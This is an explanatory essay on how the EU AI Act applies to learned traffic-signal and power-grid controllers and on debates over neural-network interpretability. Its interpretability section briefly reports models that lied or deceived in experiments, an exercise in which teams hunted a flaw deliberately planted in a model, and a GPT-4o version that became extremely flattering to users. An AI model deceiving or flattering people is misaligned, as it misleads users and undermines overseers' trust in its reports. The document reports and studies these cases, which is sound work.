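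An amending regulation changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the official text, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component can qualify either because it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or because its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

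Recital 55, an older passage in the Act's preamble, complicates this. As the Austrian regulator RTR quotes it in *Risk levels of AI systems*, the recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people "but which are not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits this description well, but a signal controller fits it badly because a junction needs something to change the lights. If the junction can fall back on a fixed-time plan, however, the learned controller is not strictly necessary.

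The European Commission interprets the Act in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The draft came out seven weeks before the amending regulation was signed, so the final guidelines may differ.

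*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (McCann FitzGerald, 2026) identifies three conditions in the draft for a system to be high-risk. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must serve one of the listed sectors, and its deployer must be a "critical entity", which a member state has designated under a separate directive. The same signal controller could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. The directive covers road authorities that control traffic, but not public bodies for which traffic control is a non-essential part of their work, which may exclude many town councils. A national grid operator is much more likely to qualify as a critical entity.

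In the European Commission's examples for traffic signals, whether software is high-risk depends on whether it changes the lights. *Critical Infrastructure*, the web page that lists the examples, classifies a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes. It also classifies a control system that can prioritise certain road users as high-risk, for reasons that include collisions between crossing streams of traffic and gridlock that holds up ambulances.

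The collision argument is weak for a learned policy that can choose only among permitted phases, because fixed rules already prevent conflicting greens. The gridlock argument is stronger, because a policy that never gives a side street a green light could trap an ambulance there. The exclusion for products that only optimise delay does not apply if a malfunction would endanger people. A policy that controls the lights for a critical entity is therefore probably high-risk, while one that only suggests new timings to an engineer probably is not.

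The European Commission's electricity examples are harder to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check. Programs that warn the control room of an impending outage or forecast grid imbalances are not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect grid stability.

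Several of these exclusions rest on the argument that the software only informs a person who decides. Yet the European Commission states in the draft guidelines that human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk, and that a provider cannot avoid that classification just by requiring human approval. The examples are easiest to reconcile if classification depends on how directly a software failure could cause harm, whether or not an operator is present.

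None of the examples is a program that recommends or carries out switching. Automatic load shedding seems clearly to be a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent a collapse. A policy that switches lines by itself probably qualifies too, since one bad action can start a cascade. TenneT's GridOptions probably does not, because operators use it the evening before and check its strategies in their usual simulator. It also has no trained policy, so it may not be an AI system under the Act.

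An assistant that recommends switching actions during an incident is a borderline case. Its provider might use Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare a human assessment. McCann FitzGerald expect this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a grid does more than prepare an assessment. Selling a neural network and an AI safety filter as separate products would not help either, since the European Commission would assess components with a joint purpose as one system.

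### What Articles 13, 14 and 15 require

The 2026 amendments left these three articles unchanged, and none of them requires an interpretable model.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This wording suggests that some compliant systems will have no such ability.

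Article 13 of the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency. For a switching assistant, the simulated effects of each action and a record of where the assistant fails might be enough. There is an argument for a stricter reading, since Recital 72 states that deployers should be able to understand how the system works, and a grid operator can hardly do so if even the provider cannot explain the network's choices. But recitals guide the interpretation of a law without adding duties to it. The Act thus does not impose the compulsory explanation that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has objected to.

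Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which persuasive explanations can increase
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available
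- disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

A post-hoc explanation could be one of these interpretation tools. The article also requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which matters for controllers that act within seconds. Staff overseeing traffic signals can watch for unusually long waits and switch the junction to a fixed-time plan. For emergency load shedding, oversight has to consist mainly of limits and tests agreed beforehand.

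Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured. For a controller, the most meaningful measures would be closed-loop results such as average delay or the number of blackouts. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backup plans. A signal provider would therefore need to test how its controller handles failed detectors and delayed actions, whichever kind of policy it sells. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs distort later inputs.

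Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy rather than the highest achievable one, so it does not oblige a city to buy a neural network that slightly outperforms a formula, or favour the formula. Providers will largely assess their own compliance, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that currently involve outside assessment bodies. Authorities can still inspect the documentation later.

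American guidance addresses explanations more directly, although it is voluntary and does not come from a grid or security regulator. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes that a system give reasons for its outputs, that users be able to understand those reasons, that the reasons correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and that the system operate only within the conditions it was designed for. Article 13 does not explicitly require the reasons to be correct. A voltage explanation that credited the wrong bus would violate the American principle, but a provider might still argue that the system as a whole was transparent enough for the Act.

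### The exception in Article 86

The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover high-risk systems under point 2 of Annex III, including all the traffic and electricity controllers in that category. For other Annex III systems, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person, such as someone refused a loan after an AI credit assessment, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

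The Act does not give a reason. The most likely one is that these systems manage flows of vehicles or power and do not assess individuals. A red light stops everyone on the approach and would rarely affect any of them significantly enough to trigger the right anyway. Article 27 supports this interpretation, because it also exempts point 2 systems from the fundamental rights assessment that public bodies must otherwise carry out. Security may be another reason, since a detailed explanation of why a grid controller cut off a district could help an attacker. Article 49 is consistent with this concern, as it requires providers to register infrastructure systems nationally, while most other Annex III systems go into an EU database.

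The exception matters most for load shedding. If a learned controller cuts power to a neighbourhood where someone depends on a ventilator at home, the effect on her health could be severe, whether or not the controller singled her out. Without the exception, she might have a claim to an explanation from the grid operator. The exception removes only this individual right, and the provider's duties under Articles 13 to 15 still apply.

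### One signal controller in two versions

Suppose a provider offers two versions of a signal controller to a road authority that is a critical entity. Both use the same detectors, choose among four phases every five seconds, and can fall back on a fixed-time plan. One is a neural policy that displays KernelSHAP scores for each decision. The other is a short formula that a search program found in a simulator. Like the formula extracted from CoLight, both wrongly give ten vehicles on a main road with a green light more weight than 25 cars waiting on a side street.

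Article 13 requires the provider to warn the authority about foreseeable risks. The provider can calculate from the formula that the side street gets a green light only once more than 30 cars are waiting, but it will find this fault in the neural policy only if a test happens to include steady traffic on the main road. The formula may therefore come with a longer list of known faults, which a careless buyer could mistake for a sign of lower quality.

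For Article 14, an alarm for long waits would alert staff in either version, and they could switch to the fixed-time plan. With the formula, they could also see why the side street was waiting and how many more cars it would take to change the lights. The attribution scores might correctly show that traffic on the main road counted most, but they would not give that number. Staff could find it by running the neural policy on different queue lengths, so a tool for such trials would help them more than the scores.

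Article 15 requires the same tests of the neural policy and the formula. If the neural policy cut average delay by 20 percent and the formula cut it by 18 percent, either could be accurate enough.

The attribution scores are thus neither required nor sufficient for compliance. The provider could leave them out and rely on good instructions, alarms and a manual override. If it includes them to help staff interpret the output, it should be able to show that they match the policy, for example by comparing them against randomly chosen inputs, which the voltage study did not do. Article 14 requires that staff be able to interpret the output correctly, and scores that fail this test would make that harder.

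A simple, readable formula can still fall under the Act. The preamble excludes systems based on rules defined only by people, so a max-pressure rule written by an engineer is probably not an AI system, but a formula found by a search program probably is, even if it is identical to the engineer's rule.

### When the duties begin

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Its stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. The standards could turn phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" into something a provider can test. The postponement covers Articles 13 to 15. Article 86 kept the original date, although the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December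 2027.

Systems already on the market by then, and later copies of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that sells its first controller in November 2027 could go on selling identical ones. Even so, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and these should include most traffic signals that fall under point 2. It is less clear whether this deadline covers grid operators, some of which are state-owned.

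The amendments do not settle whether retraining counts as a significant design change, and much will depend on this for learned controllers. Retraining a neural policy on new traffic data can alter every weight and change its behaviour in rare situations, even though its inputs and purpose stay the same. If an engineer instead raises one weight in a formula, the provider can work out which decisions will change and can better argue that the design is still the same.

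## Machine intuition and the choice of interpretability method

The AI Act allows providers to sell controllers whose individual decisions nobody can explain. Some researchers go further and doubt that anyone should expect explanations from a neural network, because skilled people cannot explain many of their own decisions either. Machine intuition is an informal term for a trained network's ability to reach good decisions without reasons anyone can state. The term does not identify a mechanism inside the network, and engineers cannot measure the ability. But if the comparison with people holds, engineers should judge a controller mainly by its results, as they would judge an experienced colleague, and expect less from explanations of single decisions.

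### Recognition without reasons

Herbert Simon wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition," and that people have no access to the processes by which they recognise familiar things. Falchi, a computer scientist, applies this idea to neural networks. He starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's comparison of a doctor who recognises a disease from a patient's face with a small child who points at a dog and names it. Both do the same thing, and neither knows which clues led to the answer. An image-recognition network also names the dog without indicating which clues it used. Falchi thinks Simon's point holds for networks too, because engineers can monitor everything that flows through one and still not understand the process.

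Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott draw a similar parallel in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They cite a phrase associated with the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "we know more than we can tell". People absorb much of what they know about their surroundings without noticing, and this tacit knowledge guides their actions. A driver who picks one parking space over the one next to it often cannot say why, because many small influences shaped the choice.

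In *The limits of explainability*, Joi Ito (2018) of the MIT Media Lab gives the example of an expert skier, who cannot explain what she does and could not have learned it from written instructions. He argues that when people put such knowledge into words, the words only summarize it. He describes the neural networks of the time as pattern recognition without any understanding of objects, and notes that they need huge amounts of data where a child needs a few examples. His prediction about machine intuition concerns future machines that learn intuitive models of the physical world, which may make suggestions that they cannot explain or that are too complex for people to follow.

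In a 2018 interview quoted by Hendrycks and Hiscott, Geoffrey Hinton said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. Researchers tried for decades to write rules for recognising objects in images, and their failure is evidence that no short set of rules exists. This is a stronger point than the example of the skier who cannot state the rules of skiing, because a coach with slow-motion video might still work some of them out. In a later interview with Persuasion, Hinton said that researchers in symbolic AI, the older approach of programming explicit rules of reasoning, had concentrated on deliberate thought and neglected intuition.

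### The case against short explanations

Hendrycks and Hiscott turn these observations into an argument against mechanistic interpretability, which is research that tries to explain a neural network by finding the internal parts and computations that produce its behaviour. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. A network's abilities are stored in its weights, which take up terabytes in the most advanced models.
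2. People can only work with a short explanation, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte.
3. If such an explanation were complete, engineers could probably build a far smaller model with the same abilities, so the network would be needlessly large.
4. Networks need much of their complexity, because in many situations no simple rule gives the right answer.
5. A short explanation must therefore leave out many unusual situations, or edge cases.
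6. Edge cases are often where the dangers arise.

They conclude that a short explanation is of little use for safety, and that mechanistic interpretability should receive less money and talent.

The claim about edge cases matters most for a grid. An explanation with 98 percent fidelity is wrong about roughly 2,100 of the 105,120 decisions a grid controller makes in a year, and those 2,100 could include every critical decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who warns that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

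The claim that networks need their complexity is harder to assess, because it depends on the task. A policy picked at random would almost certainly need a long description. Suppose a junction has two phases and ten detectors, each of which reads busy or clear. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ situations, and therefore $2^{1{,}024}$ possible policies. Only $2^{200}$ descriptions are 25 bytes (200 bits) long, so almost none of the policies can be described that briefly. But training does not pick policies at random, and a good policy may be as simple as giving green to the road with more busy detectors.

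Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument with the record of earlier methods. Saliency maps, for example, mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. If a map describes what the network has learned, it should change when researchers replace the learned weights with random numbers. Researchers who tried this found the maps barely changed, including those produced by a technique called Guided Backpropagation. The maps looked convincing because they highlighted the parts of the image that a person would have chosen.

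An engineer could run the same test on the voltage controller with written explanations by randomising the policy's weights, recalculating the KernelSHAP scores and checking whether the same buses still rank highest. KernelSHAP would probably pass, because it works from the policy's outputs and a random network has different outputs. Passing would rule out only one kind of failure, since scores can depend on the weights and still credit the wrong bus. The written explanations might well fail, because the language model can produce a plausible justification almost without using the scores.

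In other cases, the explanation was partial or took a lot of work to find. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour one way of studying a network's internals, representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and ignores the role of each one. Researchers could record the activity of a grid controller's network before high-demand and low-demand evenings, then subtract the low-demand average from the high-demand average. They could then add this difference to the network's activity on a quiet afternoon. If the controller began to switch lines as it does before a peak, the difference would probably represent expected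 demand. Hendrycks has a stake in this approach because his team helped develop it.

### Where the controllers turned out to be simple

The readable traffic rules directly test whether networks need their complexity. Formulas extracted from the MPLight network controlled the simulated junctions about as well as the network did, and one of them takes up about 1/200 of the storage. The network was therefore larger than the task required, as the argument implies for any network that can be explained briefly and completely. MPLight is also tiny compared with a language model, so the contrast between terabytes and a paragraph does not apply to it. Hinton's remark about pedestrians supports the same conclusion, because engineers had workable rules for traffic signals long before anyone trained a network to control them.

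The evidence from less routine conditions is more favourable to networks. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the neural predictions in their traffic planner with calibrated formulas, travel time during accidents rose by about a third. Accidents are edge cases, and a better formula might exist, but Nguyen and colleagues did not find one. On the grid, the 100-leaf tree outlasted its neural teacher, but the teacher was weak, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much complexity a strong controller would need.

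A short description does not imply a small model, though the argument also assumes it does. The greedy rule, for example, is short to state but slow to run, because it simulates every switching action before choosing one. Engineers can train a network to imitate such a rule, as Hassouna and colleagues did. The network may have millions of weights because they make it fast, even though the rule it approximates is simple. An engineer who knows the rule already understands most of what the network does, and can concentrate on finding the states where the two disagree.

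Short explanations of a network can leave out edge cases, but this objection does not apply in the same way to short controllers. A formula that sets the lights determines the decision in every situation, so reading it leaves nothing out. The decision may still be bad. The formula extracted from CoLight could keep 25 cars waiting on a side road indefinitely, but an engineer can find that fault by working through the formula.

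### When an intuition deserves trust

Patients and passengers don't usually ask for a full account of a professional's skill, but they have reason to ask how the professional acquired it. Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the skill of experienced professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to settle when each of them was right. They concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate, which is possible only if the task is predictable.

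Falchi applies both conditions to neural networks. A network needs a training set that is large, which takes the place of long practice, and that represents the environment in which the network will work. An environment can be predictable even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, a good move improves a player's chances without guaranteeing a win, and players can still learn which moves are good.

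Daily traffic at a junction largely meets the two conditions. Rush hours recur at similar times, queues grow and shrink in similar ways, and the effect of a green light on waiting times can be measured within minutes. A controller that decides every few seconds gets feedback on thousands of decisions a day. The conditions stop holding when the traffic changes, for example after a bridge closes. Kwesiga and colleagues found that policies trained on one pattern of journeys did worse on very different patterns.

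Blackouts meet neither condition well. They are rare, and each has its own combination of weather, demand and faults. Suppose a controller has come through $n$ severe disturbances without a failure, and that the disturbances are independent. To be 95 percent confident that its chance of failing in the next one is below $p$, an engineer needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 .$$

For $p$ = 1 percent, $n$ must be at least 299. A grid with two severe disturbances a year would take about 150 years to reach that number. After ten years and 20 disturbances without a failure, the chance of failure could still be as high as 14 percent. A junction has about 500 weekday rush hours a year, so it could provide the same amount of evidence about gridlock in roughly seven months.

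The feedback on a grid can also be misleading. Suppose a policy leaves the grid for an hour in a state where losing one line would cause a blackout, and that line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in that hour. In 9,999 of 10,000 such hours nothing happens, and the policy receives the same reward as one that kept the grid secure, or maybe more, because security costs money. Training on ordinary operation would therefore teach the policy to take the risk, unless engineers add a penalty for the insecure state.

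Engineers can simulate 300 storms in an afternoon, which gives a controller enough examples to learn from. In the power-network competitions, a simulated opponent supplied such examples by cutting lines far more often than they fail in reality. But a controller trained this way learns the regularities of the simulator. If the opponent cuts one line at a time and a real storm brings down three neighbouring lines, a perfect record in simulation is little evidence of how the controller would handle the storm.

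The same conditions limit human intuition. An operator may be good at relieving ordinary congestion, but if she has never experienced a blackout, she lacks the practice that would make her instincts about one reliable. In Ito's example, people judge quickly and well whether a stack of blocks will fall, but they cannot do the same for a photograph of precariously balanced rocks, because it lies outside their experience. In an unfamiliar emergency, an operator can instead reason slowly and run simulations.

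Falchi recommends this combination for machines too, citing AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its networks estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a tree search then chose the move. In the leading grid agents, a neural network likewise proposes a shortlist and a simulator tests it. In Falchi's terms, the network supplies intuition and the simulator supplies deliberate calculation. An engineer who doubts the network's suggestions in rare conditions can give the search more time and a longer list to check.

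### The case for looking inside

The strongest disagreement with Hendrycks and Hiscott comes from people who think researchers can understand networks. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) compares the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, an AI company that does much of this research and hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it. He expects such scans to become reliable within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims to detect most model problems by 2027.

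Most neurons in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. Anthropic's researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as hedging or hesitating. The researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

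Interpretability researchers also trace circuits, which are groups of features that activate one another. When a user asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to activate one for Austin. A comparable circuit in a grid controller might connect a falling wind forecast to an expected overload and then to a switching action. This would show an operator which later problem the action was meant to avoid, which attribution scores and one-step simulations cannot show.

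Amodei also describes an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the tools were necessary, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in training. Hendrycks and Hiscott report less favourable results for sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind gave the method lower priority in March 2025, and a simple baseline was better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

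Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, offer the best evidence against the idea that large networks can't be explained. They describe a study by Chris Olah's team of a circuit that detects curves in an image-recognition network. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, slightly more than the whole policy network for the four-way junction. The team found which neurons respond to curves, traced their connections back to the input, and tested them with artificial images to rule out that they detect only certain curved objects. The resulting explanation is short: early neurons detect short edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves.

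One of the researchers then built the same circuit by hand, setting the weights according to this description. The hand-built circuit responded to test images much as the original did. It also had the same structure as the original, so the short description explained the network without making it much smaller. The description could be short partly because many of the neurons do the same job at different angles. Curves in images are very regular, though, and a policy that has learned dozens of unrelated exceptions would have no such short description.

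Kästner and Crook also explain how this research can find problems that testing may miss. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, labelled an apple as a phone when someone stuck a note with the word "phone" on it, an error that ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. Highlighting the note as the important part of the image would not have explained why the model relied on it. Researchers found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which let them predict how the model would respond to other labels.

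Kästner and Crook consider this kind of knowledge crucial for human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, although that provision only requires people to understand a system's capacities and limits. They accept that the research is slow and expensive, and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. They also count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, so their disagreement with Hendrycks and Hiscott is partly about what the term covers.

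Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. Biologists study far less accessible systems and have not given up. But Potts, who works in the field, concedes that gains in AI safety so far have come mostly from behavioural tests, changes to training and sound software design. His example is a version of GPT-4o that became extremely flattering towards users. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it through further training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the network's internals to find or fix the problem.

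The evidence on both sides comes mainly from image and language models. A controller for one junction is much easier to study, and researchers can run any experiment on a copy of it. But a readable formula is also most likely to be good enough at a single junction, so there is less reason to spend months studying the neural network. That effort would be easier to justify for a large grid controller that no readable policy can match, provided that the findings still held after the controller was next retrained.

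### Explaining machines as we explain people

Engineers could instead give the kind of explanations that people give one another. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that these are often good enough to judge whether a decision was justified. For example, a town council that bans tall buildings explains what it believed and what it wanted, such as protecting recreational facilities, without describing what happened in its members' brains. Machines now make decisions that people used to make, and Zerilli thinks the same standard should normally apply to both.

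Zerilli bases this on a similarity between neural networks and brains, an idea he takes from the psychologist David Marr, who wrote in 1977 that some abilities depend on many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". People can hold a simple model in mind as a whole, and can inspect a long list of rules piece by piece. With a neural network or a brain, they can at best follow the individual steps without understanding what the steps do together.

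Zerilli holds that a good explanation must be brief and must predict what the system will do in other cases. The second requirement makes an explanation testable. Suppose an assistant explains that the policy split a substation because it expected a certain line to overload at six o'clock. An engineer can rerun the policy with a forecast of low evening demand. If the policy still splits the substation, the explanation is wrong.

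Zerilli accepts idealised explanations that do not describe how the network actually works, as long as they predict its behaviour. This is risky for a controller. If demand in two towns always rises and falls together, an explanation that names the wrong town still predicts every action. It fails once the towns' demand diverges, which is the kind of change an engineer would want to anticipate. Zerilli says that malfunctions may require a deeper understanding of the system, so his standard would not be enough for investigating a blackout. He also wrote mainly about systems that assess people, such as parole applicants, who may want to challenge the result.

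*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) also starts from the similarity between people and networks. In its example, a bank's neural network gives a customer named Lucie a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's 150,000 or so connections and every calculation, but she still does not know what the number 13,483 in the middle layer has to do with her. Cappelen and Dever point out that looking inside a human skull would be just as unhelpful, yet people interpret one another. Theories of meaning explain this partly by things outside the head, such as a speaker's connections with the world and other people, and Cappelen and Dever want to adapt these theories to AI.

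This approach can show what a controller's output means. If the critic in a traffic controller outputs −60, the number stands for expected future delay because engineers trained the critic to predict that delay, and nobody has to inspect its weights to know this. But an operator usually wants to know why the policy chose an action, and Cappelen and Dever are only cautiously hopeful that such theories will help identify an AI system's reasons.

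A serious objection to both proposals is that people's stated reasons may be unreliable, in which case holding machines to the same standard would require little of them. The driver who cannot say why she chose a parking space may, if pressed, mention the shade of a tree that she had not noticed at the time. Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's reasons reflect their motives, and that knowing those reasons may rarely let an observer predict their choices.

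He replies that a machine's reasons should be at least as faithful as a person's, partly because the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. That reply is weaker for recent language models. Amodei refers to experiments in which models lied or deceived, although the researchers had guided their training in a somewhat artificial way. He compares asking a model about deception to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, because the answer may be informative but is clearly unreliable.

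A PPO policy's output does not include reasons for its actions. In the voltage system, the language model invents all of them afterwards. But engineers can rerun the policy with one measurement changed, which nobody can do with a person. Society accepts weak explanations from people partly because it cannot test them this way, but that does not justify accepting weak explanations from a controller, which engineers can test.

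### Track records, enforced limits and readable rules

The comparison with intuition therefore favours testing a controller's behaviour over asking for its reasons, at least for tasks with regular conditions and good feedback. The tests have to actively look for failures. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to expose its weaknesses, with interpretability as a long-term investment. For a grid controller, a program could search for the combination of outages and demand that brings the grid down fastest. Engineers would learn more from one day of searching that found such a combination than from a thousand ordinary days without trouble.

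Where good feedback is scarce, engineers can restrict what the controller may do. The safety layer in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* is an example. At each step, the policy proposes an action $\tilde a_t$, and the shield simulates its effect one step ahead. The action that reaches the grid is

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \tilde a_t & \text{if } \max_\ell \hat\rho_\ell \le 1 \\ \text{the safe action with the fewest changes from } \tilde a_t & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

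where $\hat\rho_\ell$ is the predicted loading of line $\ell$. To save time, the shield looks for replacements only in a small, precomputed set of actions. Suppose the policy proposes to split a substation and disconnect a line, and the simulation predicts a loading of 1.08. Splitting the substation alone would give 0.97, while a different action with three changes would give 0.90. The shield picks the split alone, because it stays closest to the proposal. An engineer can check all of this without knowing why the policy made the proposal.

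The shield was tested on the 14-substation grid in 30 episodes of up to 200 steps, or just under 17 hours:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 164.3 | 0.92 |
| PPO policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 |
| Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 |

The shield improved the policy's survival by about 14 percent. The last row shows that safety depends on the policy's quality, although the paper presents the two as independent. Shielded random actions lasted about half of the nearly 200 steps expected if the shield alone could keep the grid safe. Looking one step ahead cannot prevent a series of permitted actions from leading to a state with no safe action. The shield also doesn't check whether the grid could withstand the loss of a component, so it would allow a state that breaks the N-1 rule.

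In a harder test, with a line forced out of service, the policy without a shield failed within 50 steps on average. Adding the shield helped, but it had to overrule the policy often. A two-level controller, in which a learned policy sets switching goals and the shield checks each action, lasted the whole episode with few interventions. Operators can also monitor the number of interventions. If a shield that normally overrules the policy once a week starts to do so every hour, the grid has probably entered conditions that the training did not cover, and the operator can take over before anything fails.

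A shield only enforces limits that engineers have thought of and can calculate. For traffic signals, a ban on conflicting greens and a maximum waiting time cover the worst outcomes, and both are easy to enforce. In power grids, thermal limits and N-1 security are also well defined, but checking them takes far more computation. These shields cannot determine whether a permitted action is good, so engineers still have to assess the policy's quality by testing or reading it.

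At a traffic junction, readable formulas perform about as well as good neural networks, which removes the main reason for tolerating a policy that nobody can explain. An engineer can often both test such a formula as thoroughly as a network and correct a fault by changing a term. On a large power grid, nobody has yet shown that a short policy matches the best agents, so a network that proposes actions and a simulator that checks them is a more realistic choice.

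Studying a model's internals is most useful where there is no readable rule or calculable limit. One example is the software that counts vehicles in camera images for a signal controller. Nobody has found short rules for recognising cars in images, and no power-flow equation can show that a count is wrong. If the software shared CLIP's weakness, it might count a bus with the word "taxi" on its side as a taxi. Engineers could find wrong counts by comparing them with data from sensors in the road. If they also found the neurons that respond to both vehicles and words, they would know which other signs and advertisements to test.
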